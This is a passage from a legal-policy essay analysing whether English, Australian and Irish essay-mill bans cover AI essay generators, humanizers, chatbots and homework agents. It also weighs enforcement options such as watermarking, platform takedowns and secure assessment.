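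Gaumann and Veale expected AI to reduce the risk of blackmail, and a student who uses a large company's chatbot probably has little to fear. Agents from small companies may bring the risk back. A student who signs up for Silent Student gives an obscure company access to their school account, and blackmailers at essay mills already demand this kind of access. There are no known cases of blackmail by an AI service.

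A seller can also rebrand an AI product within hours. On the morning of Tuesday 24 February 2026, Einstein's website promised that the product "submits your homework — automatically". By that afternoon the site called it a "personal tutor" that guided students step by step, and by Thursday Einstein was gone, according to The Cheat Sheet's *(424) LMS Killer Einstein Rebrands, In Hours, Then Dies*. The newsletter doubted that the software had changed in those hours and called the new description "tutorwashing".

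The site closed after the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem threatened legal action over its use of the name, according to Times Higher Education's *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI's rise?*. The threat had nothing to do with cheating, and a different name would have avoided it. About seven months later, Silent Student was offering much the same service, though nothing is known to connect the two companies.

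## Whether the existing laws cover AI tools

Silent Student sells completed coursework, as an essay mill does, but uses no human writers. None of the three bans mentions software, and no court has decided whether any of them applies to an AI product, so any answer is a prediction based on the wording of the Acts.

Gaumann and Veale made the most detailed prediction in their 2024 paper, *AI providers as criminal essay mills*. They argue that the English and Australian bans may apply even to general-purpose chatbots, because both laws define the prohibited service broadly and neither requires proof that the provider intended to help anyone cheat. A student could often get the same result from a general-purpose model as from a wrapper built on it, so it is hard to explain why only the wrapper would count as a cheating service. Gaumann and Veale think Ireland's offence without an intent requirement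 probably excludes AI.

They concluded that these laws are a poor way to regulate general-purpose AI, although the laws already do so "on paper" in some countries. They did not recommend prosecuting chatbot companies and, according to Times Higher Education, considered such prosecutions highly unlikely.

### One student and five products

Suppose a university student has to write a 2,000-word history essay and take a short online quiz. Both count towards the final mark, and the university forbids using AI for either. The student gives the essay brief, including the marking criteria, to four products. A paid essay generator writes the whole essay, and so does a general-purpose chatbot whose terms forbid academic dishonesty. A humanizer rewords a draft, and a reference tool finds sources for it and adds citations. An AI agent then logs in to the course site, answers the quiz and submits it.

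The table shows whether the company behind each product would probably break the supply rules if the student were in England, Australia or Ireland. It assumes that each company is a business and that the country's law reaches it.

| Product | England | Australia | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid essay generator** | Likely offence | Likely breach, if software can do "work" | Offence if the seller intends an unfair advantage |
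| **Humanizer** | Arguable | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| **Reference tool** | Unlikely, unless finding sources is a main part of the task | Unlikely, with the same exception | Unlikely |
| **General-purpose chatbot** | Arguable, but the diligence defence may succeed | Arguable; a civil case is more likely than a criminal one | Unlikely for the essay; arguable for answers during an exam |
| **AI agent** | Likely offence | Likely breach, if software can do "work" | Likely offence |

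The essay generator and the agent are the easiest cases because they do the whole task and their sellers usually say so. A chatbot company would probably rely on the diligence defence in England, the meaning of "work" in Australia and its lack of intent in Ireland.

### Whether software can complete an assignment

The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* treats supplying usable material as completing an assignment, and it does not require the material to have a human author. An AI-generated essay therefore fits the English definition as easily as a ghostwritten one. A quiz also counts as an assignment, because the Act includes any form of assessment.

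The harder requirement is that nobody could reasonably consider the finished assignment the student's own. An essay that the student submits exactly as the generator wrote it clearly meets this test. But Gaumann and Veale describe many other uses of chatbots, from outlining and searching for sources to co-writing and polishing grammar. One conversation can include all of these, and the student may discard most of the answers. Unlike a ghostwriter, who knows that the customer ordered a finished essay, a chatbot company may not know whether it supplied a finished essay or an idea that the student rejected.

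The English ban also does not cover help that the institution permits. If the lecturer in the example had allowed all of these tools, none of the five companies would have committed the supply offence. The same answer to the same prompt can therefore be lawful in one course and unlawful in another. The Irish offences likewise depend on whether the person who set the work authorised the help.

### The Australian definition after Chegg

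The Australian definition seemed just as suitable for AI until the Chegg judgment of March 2026, in which Lenehan interpreted "work" as "the intellectual labour performed by the relevant person" rather than the product of that labour. This interpretation did not affect the outcome for Chegg.

The two readings of "work" can lead to different results for AI tools. If "work" means the product, the company has provided all of the student's task by generating the essay. If it means a person's labour, the company can argue that nobody did any. Engineers built the model, but before the student received the brief, and building a language model is not part of a history assignment. Lenehan accepted that the provider's work must have a sufficient connection with the work the student had to do, and the engineers' labour has almost no connection with it.

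TEQSA could try to avoid this problem by relying on the other half of the Act's definition, which covers "the provision of work to" students rather than "the undertaking of work for" them. A company can provide a product without undertaking any labour. But Lenehan also rejected any suggestion that "work" has a different meaning in each phrase. TEQSA would have to persuade a later judge that he was wrong, or that he was not considering software.

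The second argument is quite strong. Neither side raised AI. Lenehan preferred the labour reading partly because he thought a focus on products would be too narrow, and he warned that an overly narrow reading would deprive the ban of much of its intended use. A company that used his judgment to exclude AI would be using a broad reading to create a large exception. The concern in the explanatory memorandum he quoted was that engineers and doctors could graduate without having personally reached the required standard, and that danger is the same whether an expert or a chatbot answered the questions.

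If the definition excluded software, an essay mill could escape the ban by dismissing its writers and selling AI-generated essays to the same customers at the same price. A court would be reluctant to accept that Parliament intended this. But the definition also applies to a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, and courts are traditionally cautious about extending criminal offences to conduct that the wording doesn't clearly include.

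The Act also covers work that "could reasonably be regarded" as a substantial part of an assessment task. In the Chegg case, the parties applied this test by imagining a reasonable person in the expert's position. An essay generator has no expert, so a court would have to imagine someone else, perhaps a reasonable person who had read the student's prompt. The test would be easy to apply in this example because the brief includes marking criteria.

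A court would most likely treat a company selling finished assignments as undertaking the work through its software. But a defendant now has a serious argument that was unavailable when Gaumann and Veale wrote their study, so their conclusion about Australia is less secure. TEQSA could reduce the risk of losing by first suing a business whose staff edit or check the AI's essays, since a person would then have done at least some of the work.

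### Ireland's offences and exam answers

Gaumann and Veale think the Irish offence that doesn't require intent is mainly aimed at people who take a student's place in an exam. They point out that this offence refers to "undertaking" an assignment, while the offence of "providing" one requires intent to give an unfair advantage. An essay generator seems to fit the second offence better, because it provides an essay that the student hands in.

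Their reading is less convincing for AI agents. Section 43A, in the text from Revised Acts, lists undertaking "an assignment or any other work" separately from sitting an exam, so the offence isn't confined to exams. It also covers doing even part of the work "in the enrolled learner's stead", which an agent seems to do when it logs in as the student, chooses the answers and submits them.

The same offence also covers giving a student answers during an exam without authorisation. The provider doesn't have to take the student's place, so a chatbot that answers a question during the exam fits the wording. Section 43A doesn't define an examination, so a court would have to decide whether a short online quiz counts as one. If it does, a chatbot company could face more legal risk for a few quiz answers than for a complete essay.

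A company that did not know an exam was taking place would probably argue that such a serious offence must require some guilty knowledge, even though that requirement isn't written into the section. A company selling an agent designed for quizzes could hardly claim that it didn't know.

For essay generators, the main issue is intent. Gaumann and Veale suggest that prosecutors might prove it against a seller that promises students a first. A promise that students will not get caught would also be good evidence, since someone who only wants to study an example has no reason to fear being caught. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot with rules against cheating would be much harder to prosecute under this offence.

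### Who is responsible for the software's output

A chatbot cannot be a defendant, but that doesn't stop a court from holding its owner responsible. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on others. The statement concerns private law and harm nobody caused deliberately, so it doesn't settle a criminal case. However, a criminal court would probably start from the same premise.

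Chegg was responsible for its experts' answers either because the experts were its agents or because it had arranged for them to answer. Neither rule fits software well, because both involve another person. TEQSA would more naturally argue that the AI company provided the service itself, using a machine. The company might reply that it only supplied a tool and that the student used it. This reasonably describes a word processor, but not an AI agent that finds and completes the assignments without the student's involvement.

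A wrapper involves at least two companies, including its seller and the supplier of the underlying model. The seller could claim that the model supplier wrote the essay, but this would not help much, because England and Australia also prohibit arranging for another person to provide the service. Gaumann and Veale doubt that the model supplier would be the first target of enforcement unless it knew a lot about the wrapper's purpose. Model suppliers usually process requests automatically and have no direct contact with the student.

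Sometimes one company occupies both positions. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* notes that OpenAI hosted a customised version of its chatbot called Academic Assistant Pro, which was one of the most popular of its kind. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knew more about the purpose of this product than about the purpose of an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. But the name alone does not prove that its customers were cheating, because it could also describe a tool for academics.

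A student can avoid AI companies' services by downloading an open model and running it on a laptop. The developer has published the model, but no business is involved when the model writes the essay. Even under a broad reading of the bans, it would be hard to say that the developer provided a service for that student's assignment.

### Free chatbots and freshly written answers

Colbran, Beer and Cowling, of CQUniversity in Australia, wrote in early 2023 that ChatGPT fits the definition of a cheating service in the country's ban but "avoids regulation" if students receive it free for non-commercial purposes. They thought the company might be liable if students paid for a product that included it.

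The Australian civil penalty applies to free services too. The criminal offence requires a commercial purpose, but a company that gives students a free version partly to sell them subscriptions later may have one. OpenAI's free offer of ChatGPT Plus before final exams is a good example, because the company normally charges for that product.

In England the provider must act in the course of business, but the Act does not expressly require the student to pay. In May 2022 the skills minister, Burghart, described the offence more narrowly in *HE letter from Minister Burghart on essay mills*, telling universities that it covered contract cheating services provided "for financial gain". A court would apply the Act, not the letter, although a free product from a company that hopes to profit from it would probably satisfy both. Gaumann and Veale similarly note that internet law has long treated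 websites funded by advertising as commercial even when users pay nothing. Ireland's supply offences have no commercial requirement.

A hobbyist who gives away an essay generator without any business purpose would probably not commit a supply offence in England but could still face a civil penalty in Australia.

An AI company might also rely on England's exception for material that is "published generally", arguing that anyone can use its chatbot. Gaumann and Veale reject this argument because the chatbot is generally available but a particular answer is not. Two students who type the same prompt will usually get different answers. A paid service also cannot claim that its private answer is part of a textbook or other publication.

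They are probably right, but a prosecutor would rarely need this argument. The student in the example pasted in the brief, so the chatbot prepared the essay in connection with the assignment. That is enough under the English Act, whether or not the essay counts as published. The publication argument becomes useful if the student asks a broader question, such as what caused the First World War, without mentioning an assignment, because the chatbot did not prepare that answer for the assignment but has not published it either.

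### What an AI company could have known

The English offence has a diligence defence that could be more useful to a chatbot company than to an essay mill. The company needs to prove excusable ignorance of only one of the three facts the defence covers. Gaumann and Veale describe the offence as purely one of strict liability, which makes the company's position look worse than it is.

The company could not easily deny knowing that the student "might" use the essay. The pasted brief also suggests that the student had to complete the work personally. But the company may not have been able to tell whether the lecturer permitted AI, because rules differ between universities and even between courses, and briefs often omit them. A company that advertises to everyone could plausibly say that it had no practical way to check.

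The prosecutor might reply that the chatbot could have asked the user. AI models can usually recognise an assignment, so the company cannot argue that nobody could have read millions of conversations. If the brief included the words "do not use AI", the defence would be very weak, because the company's software would have processed those words and a simple check could have found them.

Terms of use would help an AI company only a little. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* reports that OpenAI prohibited academic dishonesty in its usage policies in 2023. Under the English Act, however, a standard written term is not enough by itself to prove the defence. The company would need to show that it did something to enforce its rule, such as making the chatbot refuse to write an essay when the student said it was for assessment.

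Price could also be relevant. Discussing an Austrian law, Gaumann and Veale suggest that a provider might reasonably assume that someone who pays a lot for an essay plans to submit it, but not someone who pays very little for an automated answer. This argument would help the provider of a general-purpose chatbot more than a company that advertises a cheap essay generator to students, because the advertising is evidence for a court that the company knows why its customers are buying.

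In Australia, a chatbot company's rules against cheating would protect it from liability no better than Chegg's rules protected Chegg. In a civil case, the company would therefore have more reason to argue about the meaning of "work" than about what it knew. In a criminal case, it could claim a reasonable mistake of fact, but if nobody at the company had considered a particular student's assignment, it would struggle to show that it had any belief about that assignment.

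### Humanizers and reference tools

The English Act does not specifically address products that help students avoid detection, though lawmakers knew essay mills might use such technology. In a parliamentary debate, Lord Lucas mentioned mills using AI to disguise text based on existing sources.

Gaumann and Veale argue that a humanizer can complete "part" of an assignment, and that students who need to reword their essays to avoid a detector are unlikely to have worked independently. The second claim is too broad, because some students use these products on their own writing for fear of a false accusation. A reasonable person might still consider the reworded essay the student's own work.

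If a chatbot wrote the draft, the essay was not the student's own work even before the humanizer changed it. The humanizer's maker could therefore argue that it did not complete anything. A prosecutor could reply that the company supplied text for the assignment and that the finished essay was plainly not the student's. This defence would be particularly difficult for Phrasly because it published a guide advising readers to generate an essay with AI and then put it through Phrasly's system, so it was helping with the whole process.

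The Australian requirement of a "substantial part" is harder to meet. Rewording sentences without changing their meaning, as a humanizer can do, seems similar to the work of Claire, a thesis editor in an example IPEd quotes from the government's memorandum. The memorandum treats her work as lawful, but her university permitted editing and the student had written the thesis, so the comparison is weaker when a chatbot wrote the draft.

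The labour reading from the Chegg case probably helps humanizers too, because rewording sentences involves little of the thinking that a history essay is supposed to test. Rewording would be different in a course on writing style or translation, where choosing the words may be most of the assignment.

The reference tool is the least likely of the five products to break these laws, because adding citations usually leaves most of the work to the student. But Gaumann and Veale point out that universities often assess the process as well as the finished text. If the assignment is an annotated bibliography, which lists sources and comments on them, the tool may have done much or all of the work. Even in an ordinary essay, a student who adds sources without reading them misleads the marker, although this is easier to treat as the student's misconduct than as the company's crime.

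### Where the software does the work

Most companies that make AI models are based in the United States. Their location is less of a legal obstacle in Australia, whose ban covers foreign providers, as TEQSA's *Prohibiting commercial academic cheating services bill fact sheet* (2022) confirms. An American chatbot company would have roughly the same connection to an Australian student as Chegg did.

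Gaumann and Veale read the English Act as requiring the company to commit the offence in England or Wales. With a human essay mill, a court can at least ask where the writer worked, but a chatbot's answer may come from a data centre in a country that neither the customer nor the prosecutor can identify. A prosecutor would probably focus on the answer appearing on the student's screen in England, or on the company's English subsidiary if it had one.

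An AI agent could have a stronger connection with England than a tool that only sends the student an answer, because the agent also enters the answer into an English university's course site, sometimes from the student's own computer. Those facts might persuade a court that a substantial part of the conduct happened in England even if the company was in Wyoming. Irish prosecutors could make the same argument about an Irish college.

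### When an advertisement is enough

Gaumann and Veale argue that if a general-purpose chatbot is a prohibited service, advertising it is also illegal, however the company describes it. This is plausible in Australia, where the law prohibits advertising an academic cheating service to students. If ChatGPT were such a service, OpenAI might break the law with an advertisement that never mentioned essays.

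The English offence is narrower, because the advertisement must present the company as offering or able to provide the prohibited service. A company that advertises its chatbot for summarising meetings and planning holidays is not offering to complete assignments, even if the chatbot can do so. The Irish offences also depend on the service advertised, so a chatbot company has a good defence in both countries if it advertises only lawful uses.

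The wording of an advertisement is therefore very important. Einstein's claim that it "submits your homework — automatically" offered to do a student's work, and would probably satisfy the English test if the company directed it at students in England. OpenAI's "Here to help you through finals" could refer to revision. Perplexity's videos for Comet are harder to classify from the descriptions alone, because a court would need to see whether they offered to do assessed work or only hinted at it.

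AITaskWizard aimed its advertising at both A-level and GCSE students. The English Act generally doesn't protect GCSE pupils who are still of compulsory school age, but this would not excuse the advertisement, because it also addressed A-level students.

Even in an advertising case, prosecutors must show that the advertised service would be unlawful. A company that advertises a humanizer as a way to avoid detectors is not necessarily offering to complete an assignment, so the main legal uncertainty remains.

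The liability of social networks is also less clear than Veale suggested. He told Times Higher Education that TikTok and Meta could face criminal liability if they refused to remove an illegal advertisement after someone reported it. His claim fits the Australian and Irish offences for publishers better than the English one. A platform that loses the usual legal protection for hosting content is guilty only if another rule, such as the law on aiding a crime, makes its conduct an offence.

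### What ministers and regulators have said

British ministers have answered several questions about students using AI without discussing these offences. In *Plagiarism*, a written parliamentary answer, Hinds (2024) listed the rules for exams and universities. He mentioned essay mills only to say that the Office for Students had advised universities about them.

The following year, a member of parliament asked about undergraduates using generative AI to complete assignments. Morgan (2025), in *Higher Education*, replied that universities were responsible for their own policies and that more than 200 institutions had signed QAA's charter on academic integrity. MacAlister (2026), in *Higher Education*, gave a similar answer in March 2026, saying that universities had to detect misuse of AI and could face regulatory action if they fell below the required standards. None of the three ministers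 said whether an AI company could commit the English offence.

The questions were about plagiarism and academic standards, not the criminal liability of suppliers, so these answers do not prove that the government thinks AI companies are exempt. But ministers did not say in them that they expect the ban to apply to AI companies, and they placed the practical burden on universities.

TEQSA has been more willing to discuss AI as a threat. Campus Morning Mail's *TEQSA chief warns AI generating cheating texts* reports that Peter Coaldrake, then chief commissioner, named paraphrasing and text-generating tools among the growing dangers in a briefing to university leaders. In the reported remarks, he did not call them illegal.

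In a later submission to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on AI in education, TEQSA said that laws and institutions would have to become more agile. Future Campus' *TEQSA tackles AI* described this as a change from the agency's approach to essay mills, whose websites it was having blocked. The difference makes sense if TEQSA accepts that chatbots have many legitimate uses. Colbran and colleagues had argued in early 2023 that trying to regulate such a useful tool would put the agency at odds with the wider public.

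In its April 2024 alert, TEQSA mentioned ChatGPT separately from "illegal cheating websites", which implies, without stating, that it did not regard ChatGPT as an illegal service. Even if that was its view, it would not bind a court. Because Chegg settled, TEQSA never had to explain in court why it would treat a chatbot's answer differently from an expert's.

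## How AI cheating services could be policed

The essay mill bans are now between four and seven years old, which is long enough to support an argument about how governments should treat AI products sold for the same purpose. The argument has four premises:

1. Offences go unused unless somebody has the job of enforcing them and the money to do it.
2. A funded regulator can win against a visible company with assets.
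3. Blocking websites and removing advertisements disrupts sellers but does not eliminate them.
4. AI products cost less to relaunch than essay mills, and students have lawful substitutes for them.

If these are all true, extending a ban to AI tools would achieve little unless the government also paid for enforcement and directed it at companies it can find. Even then, many students could still get AI to do their work. But the evidence comes from three countries and mostly concerns human writers, so it may not apply to AI.

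### Testing the argument on AI products

England and Ireland have no known prosecutions, while Australia, which funded its regulator, has won a penalty against Chegg and blocked hundreds of websites. Funding may not explain the whole difference, because only Australia has a civil penalty and expressly covers foreign sellers. AI probably makes a dedicated enforcer more necessary, because an AI tool has no unpaid writer who might contact a university, and a student who got a passable essay for a few dollars has little reason to complain. The enforcer has to search for these products itself, although public advertising archives now make that easier.

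An agency can sometimes act without a new budget if the task fits its existing work. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* reports that in February 2023 the ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, questioned whether an advert by the essay mill BrilliantMinds misled students by implying that they could submit a bought essay as their own. The ASA relied on its ordinary code, not the English ban. Its rulings usually lead to a change of wording rather than a fine, so they are a mild deterrent.

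The premise about visible companies holds for AI, but it helps less than it did with Chegg. Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, and Perplexity have known addresses and plenty of money, but their products have many honest uses. The developers who openly promise that students won't get caught are often tiny and may be unable to pay a penalty. TEQSA could still sue a large AI company over particular assignments, but it would first have to persuade a court that software can do "work" under the Australian Act.

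Blocking also suits some AI products better than others. Gaumann and Veale think a regulator could block a narrow, illegal business with few side effects, although the business could easily move to a new address. Blocking a general-purpose chatbot would be politically difficult and could be challenged on free-speech grounds, and it could hurt local companies that build on the same model. Gaumann and Veale prefer cooperation backed by some regulatory power, citing OpenAI, which stopped serving Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority.

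The low cost of AI products can help regulators as well as sellers, because a developer with little invested may give up after one letter. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that somebody deleted the essay app Typeflo and its social media accounts after the newspaper contacted its registered owner. But the article also describes a crowded market where new apps constantly appear.

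Lawful substitutes are a more serious limit on enforcement. A student who loses access to a humanizer can ask a chatbot to reword the text, and the university may have supplied the chatbot. The University of New South Wales is expanding ChatGPT Edu to 80,000 students, staff and researchers while introducing new measures against AI cheating, according to iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*. Closing a cheating product can therefore make cheating less convenient and remove some tempting adverts, but students will still have software that can do the work.

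Much of the recent legislation concerns schools. *US states set new limits on AI use in classrooms* (Miller, 2026) describes new laws that preserve human oversight, restrict students' use of AI and require clearer standards for classroom tools. Oklahoma's S.B. 1734 requires every school district to adopt a written AI policy before the 2027–28 school year (FutureEd, *Legislative Tracker 2026 State AI in Education Bills*). These rules may clarify what counts as cheating, but they don't make anyone responsible for pursuing companies that sell humanizers to students.

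### A ban defined by marketing or purpose

A legislature could leave general-purpose chatbots alone and prohibit only products whose marketing or design shows that they are for cheating. Some sellers make this easy to prove. The Star reports that the seller of Duey.ai, an autotyper, tells customers who are tired, busy or out with friends that "The document looks like you wrote it". An investigator could build much of a case from screenshots of such marketing, without identifying a student or reading anyone's essays, so students would lose little privacy.

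The obvious weakness is that sellers can change their wording. Einstein, for example, went from a product that submitted homework to a "personal tutor" within a day. A law that depended on the seller's private intentions would also bring back the problem with disclaimers.

A better law would judge a service by what a reasonable person would conclude from its advertising and the product together. Florida already has a similar test for essay mills, because its advertising offences cover people who reasonably should have known that a student would submit the work. A product's design can also reveal its purpose. Autotypers fake typing errors, deletions and revisions, and it is hard to think of an honest reason to give a teacher a false record of how an essay was written. A seller could delete an incriminating advert in minutes, but could not remove the faked writing history without losing what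 customers pay for.

Even a well-worded law needs someone to enforce it. Austria's ban, passed in 2021, covers anyone who supplies work that they know, or can assume from the circumstances, a student will use for an exam, paper or thesis. Gaumann and Veale report that the same ghostwriting agencies still appeared in Austrian search results in 2023. Some refused customers with Austrian email addresses, but a student could avoid this by opening another email account.

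Humanizers are harder to classify than autotypers because honest students also use them. Detection software often makes mistakes. Five popular detectors tested by University of Florida researchers missed up to 99.6% of AI-generated text, according to The Next Web's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection was never the point* (2026). The article adds that detectors disproportionately flag work by non-native English speakers.

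A ban on every humanizer would take away honest students' protection against false accusations and leave the unreliable detectors in place. It could also cover rewording tools that help students with dyslexia. The law should therefore require evidence that a seller designed or promoted its product to disguise work the student did not do. Universities could reduce honest students' demand for humanizers by not punishing students based on a detector's score.

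This kind of ban would also cover some products built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. If the seller advertised the product for cheating, the ban would apply no matter whose computer ran the model. But it wouldn't stop a student from downloading an ordinary model and asking it for an essay.

### A safe harbour for general-purpose providers

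Gaumann and Veale propose a safe harbour that would exempt companies behind general-purpose chatbots from liability under the essay mill bans if they accepted certain duties to reduce cheating. Essay mills probably wouldn't accept these duties, so the duties would separate chatbot companies from businesses that exist to sell assignments. Veale has also argued for updating the law in England to make AI firms work with universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Call to force AI firms to help universities catch essay cheats*.

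One rule could require AI companies to watermark the text their models produce. A company would make its model slightly favour certain words, so that a long passage contained more of them than chance would explain. A university with the right software could then look for the pattern. This should be fairer to second-language students than today's detectors, which rely on a writing style that some people naturally share with AI.

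But a watermark can't show whether the university allowed the student to use AI, and heavy rewording can remove it. A student with access to the watermark detector could keep rewriting until the text passed. Gaumann and Veale therefore suggest that legislation may have to reserve detection tools for genuine institutions. They also warn against giving companies like Turnitin too much control over the technology.

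Another duty would be to keep a temporary record of requests related to exams. It would work roughly like this:

1. Universities give their exam questions to AI companies securely, through a shared organisation.
2. The companies keep their models' answers to related requests for a limited time.
3. Universities compare students' submissions with the stored answers and retrieve any close matches.

The records would stay on the AI companies' servers, so students could not use the system to test whether their own text would pass. The proposal could work well for a distinctive essay question but would be less reliable in mathematics or programming, where two honest students may produce nearly identical answers. A match might also occur because a student discussed a question with a chatbot after handing in the exam. A match should therefore lead to an inquiry rather than be treated as proof of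 cheating.

The loss of privacy would be considerable, because a company would have to check many people's requests to find the relevant ones. Students also tell chatbots about their health, disabilities and personal problems. A law could limit this intrusion by requiring companies to discard everything that did not match an exam question and forbidding any other use of the records. Universities would also have to trust outside companies with questions that students had not yet seen.

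When Gaumann and Veale wrote, OpenAI kept records of ChatGPT conversations but said it did not retain requests that businesses sent through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models. AI wrappers normally use an API, so a retention rule that covered only a company's own chatbot would miss many of the products that students buy specifically to cheat.

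Their third proposal would require model suppliers to help trace wrappers. A regulator would type a test question into a suspected cheating service and ask suppliers to watch for it. The supplier that received the question could identify the seller's account and close it. This looks like the most practical of the three duties, because the regulator writes the question and nobody has to collect students' work. Wrappers often rephrase requests, so the question should contain a distinctive detail that would survive rephrasing, such as the name of an invented town.

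The bargain depends on companies wanting the exemption. OpenAI has little reason to accept expensive duties in return for protection from a prosecution that nobody expects. Gaumann and Veale themselves say that governments are eager to attract AI companies. In Australia, the exemption is less valuable because the Chegg judgment's reading of "work" has given these companies another defence.

A legislature could make some of the duties compulsory. Gaumann and Veale recommend exploring a legal obligation for AI companies to enforce their own terms of use, much as European and British law already requires of some online platforms. This would strengthen rules like OpenAI's 2023 ban on academic dishonesty. However, a company that applied the obligation too strictly might refuse every request that resembled homework, including those from disabled students with permission to use AI. To avoid this,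 the obligation would have to be limited to known cheating services.

Open-weight models weaken all three duties. A seller can run one on rented computers, where the cloud company cannot easily read the encrypted requests. Gaumann and Veale expected sophisticated mills to do this, perhaps in countries that would not cooperate with investigators. They noted that the most powerful models needed expensive hardware, but many open models could already write well enough for cheating. Strict duties for model suppliers might therefore push the most determined sellers towards open models, which suppliers cannot switch off.

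### Action through intermediaries

A foreign start-up may be able to ignore a regulator, but it will find it harder to ignore its app store or payment processor. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* proposes that universities jointly pay staff to search advertising archives and report illegal services. These staff could send evidence to payment firms and model suppliers as well as to prosecutors. Any organisation can usually submit such evidence, so universities would not have to wait for a new law.

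The legal pressure on platforms would depend on the country. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide a way to report illegal content, and a platform that ignores a justified report can lose its protection from liability. Gaumann and Veale think this would cover content that breaks the Irish ban. Britain's Online Safety Act is less useful, because its definition of illegal content requires an individual victim and the English supply offence does not seem to have one. Gaumann and Veale think the advertising offence might qualify, because the person who sees the advert could count as the victim. Ireland's QQI could therefore be better placed to press TikTok than an English university would be.

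App stores have recently faced a similar problem with "nudify" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a Wired investigation that found more than 400 connected apps and domains. The apps posed as ordinary services such as language tuition. When someone installed one, a server selected the harmless or explicit version, apparently based partly on whether the person had arrived through an advert on Meta's platforms. Customers could pay through Apple and Google.

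Apple had long prohibited these apps. After the investigation, it removed 19 of them and then strengthened its rules, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026). There had been earlier warnings that year. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions 38 found earlier in the Apple and Google stores, and *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported in July that Apple had removed several after legal action. Tsai argues that Apple's reviewers cannot stop developers from changing an app after approval.

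A humanizer could use the same trick by showing reviewers a grammar checker. The stores would also have less reason to look for humanizers, because cheating apps do much less harm than nudify apps and many have lawful uses. There is no known report of Apple or Google removing a humanizer. The comparison suggests that the stores can act quickly once they receive evidence, but that their own checks are unlikely to keep such apps out.

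Giving these companies more responsibility would also let them decide what a vague law means. Gaumann and Veale see a conflict of interest, because a platform with its own AI writing tools would not want the law read broadly enough to cover them. It might remove a small competitor's product and keep selling its own similar one. A cautious company might also remove every rewording tool, and a student with dyslexia could lose software they relied on, with no practical way to appeal.

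A regulator could reduce both risks by sending the store the evidence and naming the law that the seller had broken. It could first ask the store to make the seller remove a misleading claim or a particular feature, and ask it to remove the whole app only if that failed. The seller should have a right of appeal. Investigations should also be limited to protect students' privacy, since investigators usually need to know who receives the money but not which students paid it.

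This approach still partly works against sellers that use open-weight models. They can run a model on their own computers without depending on its supplier, but they need customers and a way to charge them. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, forbids illegal content and could remove a model adapted specifically for cheating, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

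### Securing assessment instead

Universities can also change assessment so that the tools students have at home matter less. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) says that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible". It gives universities three options for a piece of work: allow AI within stated limits, design a task for which AI is irrelevant, or supervise the student. It also warns that allowing any AI use usually means allowing it for the entire task, because nobody can check where the student stopped using it.

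The guidance describes two main ways to organise secure assessment, and a mixture of the two. A university can put at least one secure task in every subject and require students to pass it. This is quick to introduce, but a degree with 24 subjects would need at least 24 secure tasks. The university can instead plan assessment across the whole degree and supervise students at a smaller number of important points. That may cost less once it is running, but it requires departments to coordinate and suits degrees with a fixed programme better than those with many optional subjects.

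Unlike the other approaches, secure assessment works equally well against essay mills, free chatbots and open-weight models. It also protects honest students, because someone who completes a task under supervision doesn't have to prove later that a detector was wrong.

British universities are already moving in this direction. QAA's *The Perfect Storm* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of students who said AI had changed their assessments rose from 32% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. QAA also held discussions with 26 students and 74 university staff. The staff wanted training and shared guidance but not formal regulation. They were discussing assessment, so this does not show that they opposed action against sellers. The students were frustrated that classmates got away with cheating and wanted effective deterrents. The participants were volunteers, and QAA acknowledges that they were probably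 more engaged with AI than most people at universities.

The main obstacle is limited resources. Staff told QAA that oral exams, frequent checks and assessments of students' working process all take more time than marking a finished essay. Universities also struggle to find rooms for large exams. TEQSA warns that teachers may simply return to timed tests, which would measure a narrower range of skills and worsen existing inequalities. An oral exam can be particularly hard for a student with a speech impairment or one who is still gaining confidence in English.

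Supervised exams are not completely secure either, as the Sydney leaks showed. SBS News' *A tiny camera. A hidden earpiece* (2026) describes exam cheating as getting harder to detect and more lucrative for sellers. Even with better assessment, universities would need investigators to pursue the people selling live answers.

TEQSA's guidance on secure assessment includes presentations, work in class and supervised practical demonstrations as well as written exams. A university can vary the format and give disabled students suitable adjustments. Asking for drafts or a record of how a student wrote an essay is a weaker alternative, because autotypers can fake the record. QAA's participants also worried that constant checks would create a culture of surveillance.

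Universities do not need to secure every assignment against cheating. An essay written at home can teach a student to research and argue, as long as the university does not treat it as proof of what they can do alone. The rules for this work need to be clear. Staff told QAA that disability services encouraged dyslexic students to use Grammarly, but that some of those students worried about breaking the rules because the software can also write text for them.

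A new Australian bill could give TEQSA more power to insist on reform. Norton (2026), in *TEQSA reform legislation*, explains that the bill, introduced in November, would make compliance with the national standards for higher education a direct condition of a university's registration. TEQSA could order a university to correct a breach within a reasonable time. The Australian Department of Education says universities would also face higher financial penalties.

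The government's stated reasons for the bill include poor governance and inadequate responses to racism, but not AI. However, the existing standards require students to demonstrate what they have learned, and TEQSA acknowledges in its guidance that improper AI use makes this harder to guarantee. If the bill passes, TEQSA could in principle order a university to fix assessments that a chatbot can complete. This might be easier than suing a chatbot company, since every Australian university is registered with TEQSA.

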